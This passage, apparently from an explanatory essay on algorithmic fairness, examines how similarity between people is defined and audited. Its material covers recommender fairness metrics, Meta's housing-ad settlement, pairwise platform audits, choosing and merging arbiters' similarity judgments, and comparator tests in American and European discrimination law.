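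### What happens when only the similarities change

Rampisela and colleagues then kept one recommender's results fixed and replaced the real similarities with invented values, which they assigned to pairs of users at random. Some sets of values made most users alike, while others made most users very different.

The standard deviation stayed the same because it doesn't depend on similarity. PUF improved as more pairs became dissimilar, even though no user's recommendations changed. With random assignment, PUF should be close to the average similarity multiplied by the average gap in quality. If the average gap is 0.2, PUF is about 0.1 when the average similarity is 0.5, and about 0.01 when it is 0.05.

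When similarities were distributed as unevenly as in the video dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.2 but PUF was almost 0. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that the standard deviation can make a recommender look less fair than it is. That follows only if a lack of overlap between users is a good reason to accept unequal quality. The video dataset has about 11 interactions per user, spread over 6,423 videos, so two people who like the same kind of video may easily have none in common. All seven recommenders had a PUF of 0.0003 or less on this dataset, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to fair treatment and how much to sparse data.

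PUF also depends on which pairs are similar. It stayed close to 0 when the researchers gave the highest similarities to the pairs with the smallest gaps in quality. It rose when they gave the highest similarities to the pairs with the largest gaps, but stayed below 0.2. UF was about 0.8 in both cases.

The choice between cosine and Jaccard similarity made no important difference to how PUF ranked the recommenders, but it changed the scores. On the larger film dataset, with quality measured by precision, PUF ranged from 0.050 to 0.055 with cosine similarity and from 0.030 to 0.033 with Jaccard. If a regulator set the maximum acceptable score at 0.04, every recommender would fail with cosine similarity and pass with Jaccard.

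*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), a thesis that includes the PUF study, warns that researchers often propose and use fairness measures without analysing their limitations. For many measures, nobody has established which recommendations would get the best or worst possible score. A platform that reports a PUF score should therefore also report how it calculated similarity and how similar its users are on average.

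### New users and feedback

A user who joined today has no history, so her overlap with everyone else is zero. PUF multiplies every gap between her and other users by zero, so the service could give newcomers useless recommendations without worsening its PUF score.

Newcomers would even improve the score, because their pairs count toward the average but add nothing to the total. If a service doubled its users by adding people with no history, only about a quarter of all pairs would consist of two established users, so PUF would fall by about three quarters even if nobody's recommendations had changed. Rampisela and colleagues avoided this problem by removing users with fewer than five interactions in the training data, but a platform that did the same would leave its newest users out of the fairness check.

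Longer user histories pose a different problem because the platform has helped create them. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2024) describe a cycle in which a platform selects a feed, and users form beliefs from it and change their actions. The platform can then use those actions to decide which users are similar.

Suppose a video service guesses that Mia likes cooking and Noor likes science, though each would enjoy both. It shows Mia only cooking videos and Noor only science videos. They can click only on what they see, so after a month their histories have nothing in common. An auditor who calculates similarity from those histories will conclude that Mia and Noor are very different users, and will accept a large difference in how the service treats them, even though the service's own guess made their histories differ.

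Part of the problem is that a record of clicks alone doesn't show whether Noor rejected a video or never saw it. The service could also record what it showed each user, and compare Mia and Noor only on videos it showed to both. This would work only if it showed them some of the same videos.

### Facebook's lookalike audiences

A bad guess about similarity usually does little harm when a platform recommends films, but in advertising it can determine who hears about a home. Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, offered advertisers a tool called Lookalike Audience. The advertiser picked a group, such as its current customers or visitors to its website, and the tool found other users who resembled them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, the company modified the tool for housing advertisements under a 2019 settlement with the National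 Fair Housing Alliance, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

In a sense, such a tool treats similar people similarly, since only users who resemble the advertiser's customers are eligible to see the advertisement. But if nine in ten of a landlord's tenants are white, users with similar interests and online habits may well be mostly white too, so the tool would tend to find more tenants like the current ones. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found persistent demographic bias in both the original tool and its successor, despite the 2019 changes.

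In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* described the lawsuit as the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's system for housing ads discriminated against users because of traits including race, religion, sex and disability, and that the algorithms that determined who received the ads relied partly on such traits. *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, from prosecutors in New York, made a similar allegation about how the tool found users who "look like" others.

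The two sides settled on the day the government filed the lawsuit, and the court approved the agreement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement includes no finding that it broke the law. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to stop offering either version of the tool for housing advertisements by the end of 2022.

### From similar users to group averages

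The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, but not to find a better way to decide which users are similar. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.

If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the advertisement's impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen), the variance is 10%. This is the total variation distance from the Lipschitz condition, applied to two audiences rather than to two people's treatment. The government calls it the Earth Mover's Distance in a letter to the court (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023), which is the measure Dwork and colleagues used to compare groups. The two distances are equal here because all pairs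 of different groups are treated as equally far apart.

When the variance is too large, the system changes how much Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf to show the advertisement to particular users. According to Imana and colleagues, the part of the system that chooses these changes uses an embedding that summarises the user and doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. Learned similarity can therefore still affect who sees the advertisement.

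The letter sets targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. By the end of 2023, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of them. For race and ethnicity, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes, the variance had to be within the same limit for 81.0% of them.

The baseline weights eligible users by how many advertisements they saw in the past 30 days. If 500 eligible men saw 30 each and 500 eligible women saw 20 each, the baseline is 60% male, even though half of the eligible users are women. Meta's past decisions about whom to show advertisements can therefore influence the baseline for its later decisions.

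Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement for counting impressions rather than people. Meta could show a landlord's advertisement once to each of 60 men and ten times to each of six women. Each sex would get 60 impressions, but ten times as many men would have seen the advertisement. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the group that sees it most, without showing it to anyone new.

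When the same real advertisements ran with and without Meta's system, the system reduced the variance, but the advertisements reached fewer distinct people and cost more per person reached. In another test, dividing the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The higher cost therefore seems to come from how Meta built its system rather than from the aim of balancing the audience.

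Under either approach, two renters with the same income and needs can see very different housing ads, as long as the totals for their groups are balanced. The settlement replaced a tool based on how closely individuals resemble each other with a form of group fairness.

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reports by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. Neither the government nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or an early end to the agreement. The agreement therefore probably expired on schedule, which would leave Meta free to change or abandon the system, although it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act. Meta had also chosen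 to use the system for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover.

### Testing pairs of users

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2021) propose an audit that compares individual users. A regulator names pairs of users who should see similar content, and an auditor checks whether they do. For example, the regulator might require similar advertisements for two users who differ only in sexual orientation, or similar medical articles about COVID-19 for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The users can be invented, so the auditor doesn't need anyone's personal data or access to the platform's code.

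Cen and Shah leave $d$ in the Lipschitz condition to the regulator, who decides which users are comparable. They do specify $D$, the difference between two feeds, by asking whether the feeds could lead to different decisions. In their test, two hypothetical, identical people each read a different feed and then decide, for example, whether to get vaccinated. The platform passes if no one could confidently tell from such decisions that the feeds were meant for different users.

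The auditor doesn't observe any real decisions. She estimates what each feed is like, for instance the average political slant of its posts, and the platform fails if

$$(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta')^\top I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta') \;\ge\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon).$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\theta'$ are the estimates for the two feeds, $m$ is the number of posts in each, and $r$ is the number of quantities she estimates. The acceptable rate of false alarms is $\epsilon$, and $\chi^2_r$ comes from a standard statistical table. The matrix $I$, the Fisher information, measures how precisely she can estimate those quantities from the posts.

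Suppose each feed has 100 posts, the auditor scores only their slant, and the scores within a feed have a standard deviation of 1. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the platform fails the audit if the feeds' average slants differ by about 0.28 or more. If the posts in each feed vary more, with a standard deviation of 2, the platform can pass with a difference of up to 0.55.

A platform can keep a profitable difference between two feeds and still pass the audit by adding more varied posts. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show people a wider range of views. They prove that under certain conditions, passing costs the platform nothing. But the platform can also comply without reducing the average difference between the feeds. That may be acceptable for political news, but for medical advice, more variety could mean more bad advice.

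The false alarm rate applies to each pair. With 100 pairs, a rate of 5% and independent tests, a platform that treats both members of every pair identically would still fail at least one test more than 99% of the time. Cen and Shah therefore let the auditor tolerate failures in a certain share of pairs, although a platform could then treat the members of a few pairs very differently and still pass.

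They use mathematics to protect the "most gullible" user, an imaginary person whose decisions depend on her feed as much as possible. If two feeds would lead her to similar decisions, they should lead everyone else to similar decisions too. Huleihel and Refael object that she may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms. They also point out that a platform could behave well during the audit and badly afterwards. Their own method follows feeds over time and averages the platform's influence over many users, but averaging can hide a strong influence on a few people.

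Neither method tells the regulator which pairs to choose. Suppose two test accounts are identical except for the sexual orientation in their profiles. A platform that ignores the profiles but infers orientation from the pages people follow would pass the test, because both accounts follow the same pages. Cen and Shah suggest that the auditor could also change clues like these pages. The regulator would then have to decide which pages are merely clues to a person's orientation and which reflect interests that advertisers may legitimately use.

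## Who should decide who is similar?

A regulator who audits a platform by comparing pairs of users has to choose the pairs, and a bank that relies on an arbiter has to choose the arbiter. Ilvento's method depends on arbiters throughout, but she leaves their selection to philosophy, policy and society. She expects the choice to be critical to whether people accept the resulting similarity function.

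### The firm and the regulator

The firm that makes the decisions is the default choice. It knows what its records mean, and it has to keep the similarity function up to date. But the function exists to limit what the firm may do, and a firm that writes its own can loosen the limit by making the distances larger. The firm may also want to please its clients. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), staff at a Danish recruitment agency said that some clients didn't want new graduates or people close to retirement, and others didn't want women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. If the similarity function followed those clients' preferences, it could place two equally skilled women far apart because one has a small child.

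A regulator doesn't profit from the decisions and can hold every lender to the same standard. It can also act as an auditor, and Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can check their condition with data that the system doesn't have. The main objection is that regulators aren't closely involved in the decisions. Each kind of decision needs its own similarity function, and a regulator oversees many companies. The US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements required balanced group totals, which are much easier to specify and check than a similarity function. It may be more realistic for a civil rights organisation to propose a function and for the regulator to approve or reject it.

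### Experts

Experts know which differences matter for a decision. Lahoti and colleagues doubt that even experts can say how similar two people are, but think experts can say who is equally deserving. But each expert may apply their own standard.

Judges are a good test because treating like cases alike is part of their job. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or required money as security. About 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates, the researchers compared the outcome of one magistrate's case with the outcomes of two similar cases, one before the same magistrate and one before the other. A magistrate decided similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did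 so only about 55% of the time.

Much of that gap could come from differences in strictness rather than disagreement about who is alike. Strictness may also explain much of the wide variation in former jurors' answers when researchers asked whether they would grant bail to COMPAS defendants. But some magistrates do seem to weigh features differently. Models fitted to two magistrates' decisions predicted opposite decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, compared with about 56% of defendants overall.

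Manchanda and colleagues also had to decide who was similar before they could measure agreement. They used a weighted Euclidean distance that gave extra weight to features such as age and type of offence, and different weights would have produced different matches. They had already removed about 18% of the cases because no simple model of the magistrate's habits could explain them, which probably made the magistrates look more consistent. When they read the records of 100 removed cases, they found that each involved a form error, events outside the county, or details missing from the data. For instance, two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but one attack was much more violent. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from experts seeing real differences that the data leave out.

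### Lay panels

A panel of ordinary people can claim to represent the public, and it costs less than a panel of experts. But its members may know little about the decision, and they may share biases that none of them notices, as Fleisher warned.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked crowdworkers about software that detects toxic online comments. They paired real comments with versions that mentioned a different group, for example men instead of women or Muslims instead of Christians. They showed each of 720 pairs to nine workers and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Workers could also answer that deleting one was more justifiable, or that treating them differently was fine either way.

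| How the researchers changed the comments | Answers calling different treatment unfair | Pairs where the majority said so |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words from a list | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| A model trained to change the group mentioned | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3, an early large language model | 83.2% | 93.7% |

Workers did not demand equal treatment in about 15% of the individual answers, although the last column makes the panel look almost unanimous. If each worker had an independent 85% chance of demanding it, all nine would do so for only 23% of the pairs. The true share is probably higher, because some pairs are clearer than others. Still, requiring all nine to agree would protect far fewer pairs than a majority vote.

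Workers disagreed much more about difficult pairs. In a later round, the researchers picked 500 pairs that one worker had wanted treated equally but for which their model's predictions were uncertain, and asked two more workers about each. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers disagreed with the first. This result supports Lahoti and colleagues, who recommend pooling many people's judgments because single judgments are noisy.

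The panel also noticed things that a word list would not capture. When the researchers changed "boys" to "Hindus" in a comment about going fishing on vacation, the result could sound like mockery. Workers often saw no need to treat such pairs alike.

To join the study, workers had to give the intended answer on nine of ten test pairs. This kept out bots and people who had misunderstood the task, but it would also exclude anyone who sincerely disagreed with the intended answers. The researchers reduced this risk by first trying the test pairs on ten other workers and keeping only the pairs that at least eight of them answered as intended. Ilvento asks whether arbiters should have to pass a "bias test". Such a test would raise the same problem, because whoever writes it decides which views are acceptable.

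Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly for high-stakes decisions, partly because the workers all lived in the United States, were not experts, and had no direct stake in the outcome.

### The people affected

People affected by a decision often know things that its designers don't. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for new school start times in Boston that was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The plan didn't account for parents with children at several schools, and it was especially hard on poorer parents with inflexible jobs, problems that any of those parents could have pointed out.

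The objection is that affected people have their own, conflicting interests. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers about an algorithm that scores reports of child maltreatment. Participants judged whether the algorithm should treat the two cases in each pair equally, and in most scenarios they showed little agreement. The study was too small to establish whether parents disagree among themselves more than professionals do. Jung and colleagues also wanted to let stakeholders define fairness however they chose, but tested their method on undergraduates.

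Kaya and Bogers interviewed a wider range of people: 10 recruiters and 16 other employees of the Danish agency, nine job seekers, and representatives of five companies. They first asked what fairness in hiring meant. Most said that everyone with the right qualifications should get the same treatment, whatever their age, gender or origin.

This is individual fairness, with "qualified" serving as the similarity function. But the interviewees meant different things by it. One employee counted personality as a qualification, and another counted fit with the company's culture. Two accountants with the same training and experience, one outgoing and one quiet, would be identical under the usual meaning but might be very different under the first employee's. Kaya and Bogers combine the answers into a definition that gives all qualified candidates the same chance of reaching a recruiter, but they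 leave open what makes someone qualified and who decides.

Later in the interview, the interviewers asked how to check whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair. Many participants now talked about groups, for example by comparing the share of women on the list with the share among all qualified candidates. The interviewers may have prompted this shift, because they had just read out a group-based definition of fairness and most participants had discussed a list with only men at the top. The sample also provides little evidence about the people most affected, since 26 of the 40 participants worked for the agency and only two of the nine job seekers were women.

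Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters. That seems sensible, because a panel without such arbiters may not know what a gap in someone's record usually means. But how much influence they have depends on what happens when the arbiters disagree.

### Merging conflicting functions

Ilvento sees disagreement among arbiters as useful, and would be concerned about any system in which they never disagreed. She traces it mainly to differences in expertise, a lack of consensus in society, and errors or bias in the data or in how arbiters see the data. Arbiters can often resolve differences in expertise by talking to each other, and an institution can correct faulty records. Where society has no shared view of who is similar, she suggests a fair procedure may be better than a guarantee about outcomes.

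A bank can't wait for its arbiters to agree on every pair of applicants, so it needs a rule for combining their distances. Suppose one arbiter puts Ann and Cal 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.6 apart. If the bank gives Ann a 90% chance of a loan, the rule determines how low Cal's chance may be.

| Merged distance | Lowest chance for Cal | Who would object to that chance |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller, 0.1 | 80% | Neither arbiter |
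| The average, 0.35 | 55% | The first arbiter |
| The larger, 0.6 | 30% | The first arbiter |

Using the smaller distance respects everyone who sees two people as alike, but the bank must then give Cal nearly the same odds as Ann even if the second arbiter is right that they are very different. Using the larger distance respects everyone who sees a difference, but it leaves Cal with little protection. Ilvento suggests using the smaller distance for minor disagreements and discussing serious ones. Her algorithm takes the largest of several learned distances, but only because they all underestimate one arbiter's distance. That reason doesn't apply when two arbiters disagree, because there is no single distance that both of theirs underestimate.

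Both rules give a lot of power to extreme arbiters. If the bank uses the smaller distance, one arbiter who sets every distance to zero forces it to treat all applicants alike. If it uses the larger, one arbiter who sets every distance to 1 removes all protection. Averaging gives these arbiters less power, but they can still gain by exaggerating. The second arbiter could raise the average from 0.35 to 0.55 by claiming that Ann and Cal are 1 apart.

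Merging can also produce demands that no arbiter made. Suppose the first arbiter considers Ann and Ben identical and puts Cal 0.6 from both, while the second considers Ben and Cal identical and puts Ann 0.6 from both. If the merged function uses the smaller distance for each pair, Ann must get the same odds as Ben, and Ben the same as Cal, so Ann and Cal must also get the same odds, although both arbiters put them 0.6 apart.

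A majority vote doesn't prevent this. If a third arbiter considers all three applicants identical, then two of the three arbiters consider Ann and Ben identical, two consider Ben and Cal identical, and two place Ann and Cal 0.6 apart. No function that obeys the triangle inequality can match all three majority judgments.

Shah shows that satisfying several standards at once can require such large changes to scores because of long chains of this kind. A minimum allowed gap limits these changes. If every standard allows a gap of at least 0.1 between any pair it protects, satisfying all of them never requires moving a score more than nine times as far as the most demanding standard would alone. That is still a large factor, and the minimum also lets the bank treat people differently when all the arbiters consider them identical.

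### Letting users choose

Dwork and colleagues suggested in their original paper that an online service could offer its users a menu of similarity functions, each protecting a different set of attributes. One user might pick a function that ignores her age, and another one that ignores his purchases. People object to different comparisons, and a menu would let them choose for themselves.

Users may not understand what they are choosing, though. Someone who rules out age may still allow her browsing history, which can reveal her age. The paper notes that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers may all be unaware of such clues. A well-designed menu could help, because whoever builds each function could account for the clues in advance.

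A harder problem is that every comparison involves two people. Suppose Ann picks a function that puts her 0.1 from Cal, and Cal picks one that puts them 0.6 apart. There is only one gap between their chances, so the service has to decide whose limit applies. If it applies the smaller distance, Ann's choice restricts how the service may treat Cal. If it applies the larger, Ann loses her protection whenever the other person has picked a looser function.

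Unlike Ilvento's ideal arbiter, users also have a personal interest in who counts as similar. A weak loan applicant gains from a function that puts her close to strong applicants, and a strong applicant may gain from one that puts them further apart. Dwork and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to apply different functions to different users, but leave the question open.

It seems safer to use people's choices as evidence for a shared function. Cheng and colleagues built software that lets each participant set the weight of every feature and see all the other cases re-sorted by their similarity to a chosen one. A designer could collect those weights from many people and look for the features they agree on, without letting anyone set the rule for her own case.

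### Publication, appeal and revision

Whoever chooses the similarity function, some people will think it is wrong, and they need a way to examine and challenge it. Publishing the formula may not be enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes design workshops on software for investigating the fairness of loan decisions. Participants liked being able to compare individual applications, but didn't understand how the software calculated similarity. They wanted to see similar applications that had led to different outcomes, and which attributes had caused the difference. A bank could therefore publish a set of invented applicants alongside its formula, with the distance between each pair and the reasons for it.

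One advantage of appeals is that they concern real cases. Ilvento hopes people will agree more easily about a specific pair than about hypothetical cases or group statistics. If an appeal reveals a mistake in one applicant's record, the bank can correct it without affecting anyone else, but if it shows that late payments count for too much, the bank has to change the function, which also changes thousands of other distances. A rejected applicant rarely knows who was accepted, though, and the bank can't simply show her other people's records, so an outside body would probably have to look for comparable applicants for her.

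The institution can also look for problems before anyone complains. Ilvento proposes asking an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute, such as race, should affect a particular judgment of how similar two people are. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same pair with that attribute hidden or changed. If their answer differs from the first arbiter's, that is a reason to review the first answer. This can catch a bias the arbiter doesn't know she has, but only if the rest of the record doesn't reveal the attribute.

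Views about similarity also change over time, and Dorner and colleagues recommend reassessing people's judgments periodically. Ilvento's proposal to learn a separate function for each arbiter and merge them afterwards would make this easier. An institution could then replace one arbiter, or change the merging rule, without asking the other arbiters to start again.

A revision can require larger changes to scores if the old standard stays in force. In Shah's example of four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a lender could bring the lower two within 1/6 of each other, and do the same for the upper two, by moving each score by 1/12, but this widens the middle gap to 1/2. If an older standard still limits the gap between neighbouring scores to 1/3, the lender has to move some score by 1/6, twice as far.

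A lender can relax a standard without changing anyone's score. If a revision raises the allowed gap between two people's scores from 0.1 to 0.4, scores that met the old limit also meet the new one. The two people lose most of their protection, but their treatment doesn't change immediately, so they are unlikely to notice unless the lender publishes each revision as well as the original function.

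## What does discrimination law require of a similarity function?

Neither American nor European discrimination law requires a similarity function or sets a scale for one. Courts decide who is comparable case by case, after the disputed decision. Even if a company publishes its similarity function, hears appeals and revises it every year, a rejected applicant may still sue, and the judge won't start from the distances the function assigns.

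Discrimination law also covers a narrower kind of unfairness than the Lipschitz condition does. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A manager who prefers one of two otherwise identical applicants because of the football team that applicant supports violates the Lipschitz condition but not Title VII.

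### The comparator in American courts

Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so most claimants have to prove it indirectly. Many use a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. The claimant first shows enough to suggest discrimination, usually by pointing to a "similarly situated" employee of another race or sex whom the employer treated better. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its decision. Finally, the claimant must show that this reason is a pretext.

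The comparator is the better-treated employee with whom the claimant is compared. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, tried to settle how similar the two must be. Its judges had sometimes required a "nearly identical" comparator, sometimes rejected that test, and sometimes applied two standards at once, which the court called a mess. It adopted a new rule requiring claimant and comparator to be similarly situated "in all material respects".

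The court gave general guidance and left later judges to work out the rest case by case. A comparator will ordinarily have behaved in the same basic way as the claimant, under the same policy and supervisor, and will have a similar work or disciplinary history. The two don't need the same job title, and small differences in their duties don't matter.

Jacqueline Lewis, a black detective, had survived a heart attack. In 2010 her police department began requiring all officers to carry a Taser and to take a five-second shock from one in training. Her doctor advised against it, so the department put her on leave. It fired her when her accrued leave ran out and she hadn't completed the paperwork for a longer absence. She compared herself with two white male officers who had failed fitness tests, one for balance and one for agility. The city gave Lewis 21 days, but it gave each of the men 90 days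 to get fit and kept one of them on leave for 449 days before dismissing him.

The majority held that neither man was a valid comparator. The city had put them on leave years later and under a different policy, and they could hope to fix their problems by training, while her heart condition was chronic. Three judges accepted the "all material respects" test but disagreed with the result. They argued that the three officers were comparable because the city had judged them all physically unfit for patrol and had put them on leave for that reason.

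The word "material" plays the same role here as the weights in a Mahalanobis distance. If only fitness for duty counts, Lewis is at distance zero from both men, but if the cause of the unfitness counts heavily, she is far from them. The judges agreed on the wording of the test, but the wording didn't specify the weights. Westen similarly argued that likeness always depends on some further standard.

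She lost the argument about comparators, but later in 2019 a panel of the same court let her go to trial on other circumstantial evidence. *Lewis* remains the test for claimants who rely on a comparator, and the Eleventh Circuit (2026) was still citing it in March.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sets a lower standard. It accepts a comparator unless the differences are large enough to make the comparison effectively useless. The Eleventh Circuit considered this standard and rejected it as too lax. The Seventh Circuit also discourages judges from sorting the evidence into categories. Judge Easterbrook (2016) wrote in *Henry Ortiz v. Werner Enterprises* that all the evidence should be considered together.

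Henry Ortiz arranged freight shipments. His employer said it fired him for falsifying records, because he had taken his name off some unprofitable loads and lowered the recorded price of others. Several colleagues testified that brokers sometimes did such things, and there was evidence that two managers regularly insulted him with ethnic slurs. For Easterbrook, the only question was whether a jury could reasonably find that the company would have kept Ortiz if his ethnicity had been different and everything else had been the same. The court decided that a jury could, and sent the case to trial.

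This test compares Ortiz with an imagined version of himself. The other brokers mattered only as evidence of how the company would have treated that imagined Ortiz, and the slurs were also evidence of this. A similarity function might capture the brokers' records, but no list of applicants' or employees' features would include what a manager said about them. Easterbrook left the *McDonnell Douglas* method in place, so comparators still matter in the Seventh Circuit, as one kind of evidence among several.

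A court must apply the same standard to everyone, whichever standard it uses. The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) concerned a straight woman who lost a promotion to a lesbian and then lost her existing job to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to produce extra evidence that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. All nine justices rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual".

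The justices also repeated that the first step of *McDonnell Douglas* was never meant to be rigid or mechanical. They were discussing what claimants must prove, not how employers may score applicants, but a court that follows that view is unlikely to accept a rule that two people are comparable whenever their distance is below 0.1.

### Comparable for what purpose?

European law defines discrimination by comparison. Under the EU's equality directives, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably, because of a protected trait, than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The EU's Court of Justice tells national judges to assess comparability concretely, in light of the purpose of the rule or benefit in dispute.

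Frédéric Hay worked for a French bank that gave its staff extra leave and a bonus when they married. French law did not yet allow him to marry another man, so he entered a civil partnership, and the bank refused him both benefits. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that he was comparable to a colleague who had married. Marriage and civil partnership still differed in other ways under French law, but those differences had little to do with a bonus for staff starting a life together. So a distance between "married" and "civil partner" that suited one legal question could be wrong for another.

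A court's choice of whom to compare can also decide the outcome. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that all the company's customers in the town were in a comparable position, whichever district they lived in. An auditor who used district as a feature when finding each customer's nearest neighbours might have compared Roma households only with one another and found perfect consistency.

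The words "would treat" allow a hypothetical comparator, a person who never existed but whose likely treatment the court can infer. Sometimes the claimant doesn't need a comparator at all. In 1990 the court held that a Dutch training centre had directly discriminated on grounds of sex by refusing to hire a pregnant woman, even though all the applicants were women. It reasoned that only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. A similarity function couldn't compare her with a man in that case, because the data include no men and a man has no equivalent of her pregnancy.

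In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) review decisions of the Court of Justice and national courts and argue that European discrimination law is critically incompatible with existing work on automated fairness. They say that automating fairness may be impossible in Europe because the law deliberately avoids a static or uniform way of testing for discrimination. This is a strong argument against using a formula to reach the final verdict, but a weaker one against using it earlier in a case. Wachter and colleagues themselves want to build fairness considerations into automated systems as far as judges' contextual approach allows.

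Flexible rules can also hide the assumptions behind them. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that moral assumptions often stay implicit in both fairness metrics and the court's reasoning. Anyone who publishes a distance between two applicants at least commits to a number that others can dispute.

### One rejected applicant

Petra and Owen apply for a job as payroll manager. Each has six years of experience. Petra scored 82 on a skills test and Owen scored 80, but Petra has spent 14 months out of work looking after a baby. The employer calculates the distance between applicants as

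$$d = \frac{\text{difference in years of experience}}{10} + \frac{\text{difference in test score}}{100} + \frac{\text{difference in months out of work}}{20}.$$

The distance between Petra and Owen is $0 + 0.02 + 0.70 = 0.72$. The employer's system gives Owen a 90% chance of an interview and Petra 30%. The gap of 0.6 is smaller than the distance, so the system satisfies the Lipschitz condition for this pair. Petra doesn't get an interview, and she then learns that the manager who set up the system had told a colleague that mothers of small children never last in the job.

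A third applicant, Theo, has the same record as Owen except for a test score of 81, which puts him at distance 0.01 from Owen. The manager dislikes Theo's old university and manually lowers his chance to 30%. Theo and Owen are alike in every trait that discrimination law protects.

| Standard | Petra, compared with Owen | Theo, compared with Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | No violation | Violation |
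| Eleventh Circuit's comparator test | Owen may not qualify, because he has no career break | No claim |
| Seventh Circuit's causal question | The manager's remark could take her to trial | No claim |
| EU law | The comparator can be an imagined man with the same career break | No claim |

In the Eleventh Circuit, Petra would argue that the career break isn't material to payroll work. Her employer would answer that work history is one of the court's guideposts. She might lose that argument and still get to trial, as Lewis did, if the remark and other evidence were convincing enough. In the Seventh Circuit, the court would consider the remark together with all the other evidence and ask whether she would have got the interview if she had been a man with the same 14-month break.

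American courts have long recognised this kind of comparison. In 1971 the Supreme Court considered a company that refused applications from mothers of pre-school children but hired fathers of children that age. Most of the people it hired for the job were women, so its overall hiring rates would not have revealed the problem, but comparing a mother with a father does.

A European judge could ask the same hypothetical question as the Seventh Circuit. The judge could also examine the penalty for career breaks without using an individual comparator. A neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

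The employer could fix Petra's case by removing the career break from the formula. She would then be 0.02 from Owen, and the gap in treatment would be a clear violation. But the same change would be wrong for a job where recent knowledge matters, say because tax rules changed completely during those 14 months. A judge can hear about the work before deciding whether the break matters for a given post, but a designer has to decide in advance and keep a separate formula for each post.

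### When a correction becomes discrimination

A second problem with the career-break penalty is that correcting it may require knowing who is a woman. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected trait. In disparate impact, a neutral practice harms one group more than others without good reason, whatever the employer intended.

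The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion highly critical of disparate-impact liability, gives a useful history of it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

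Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

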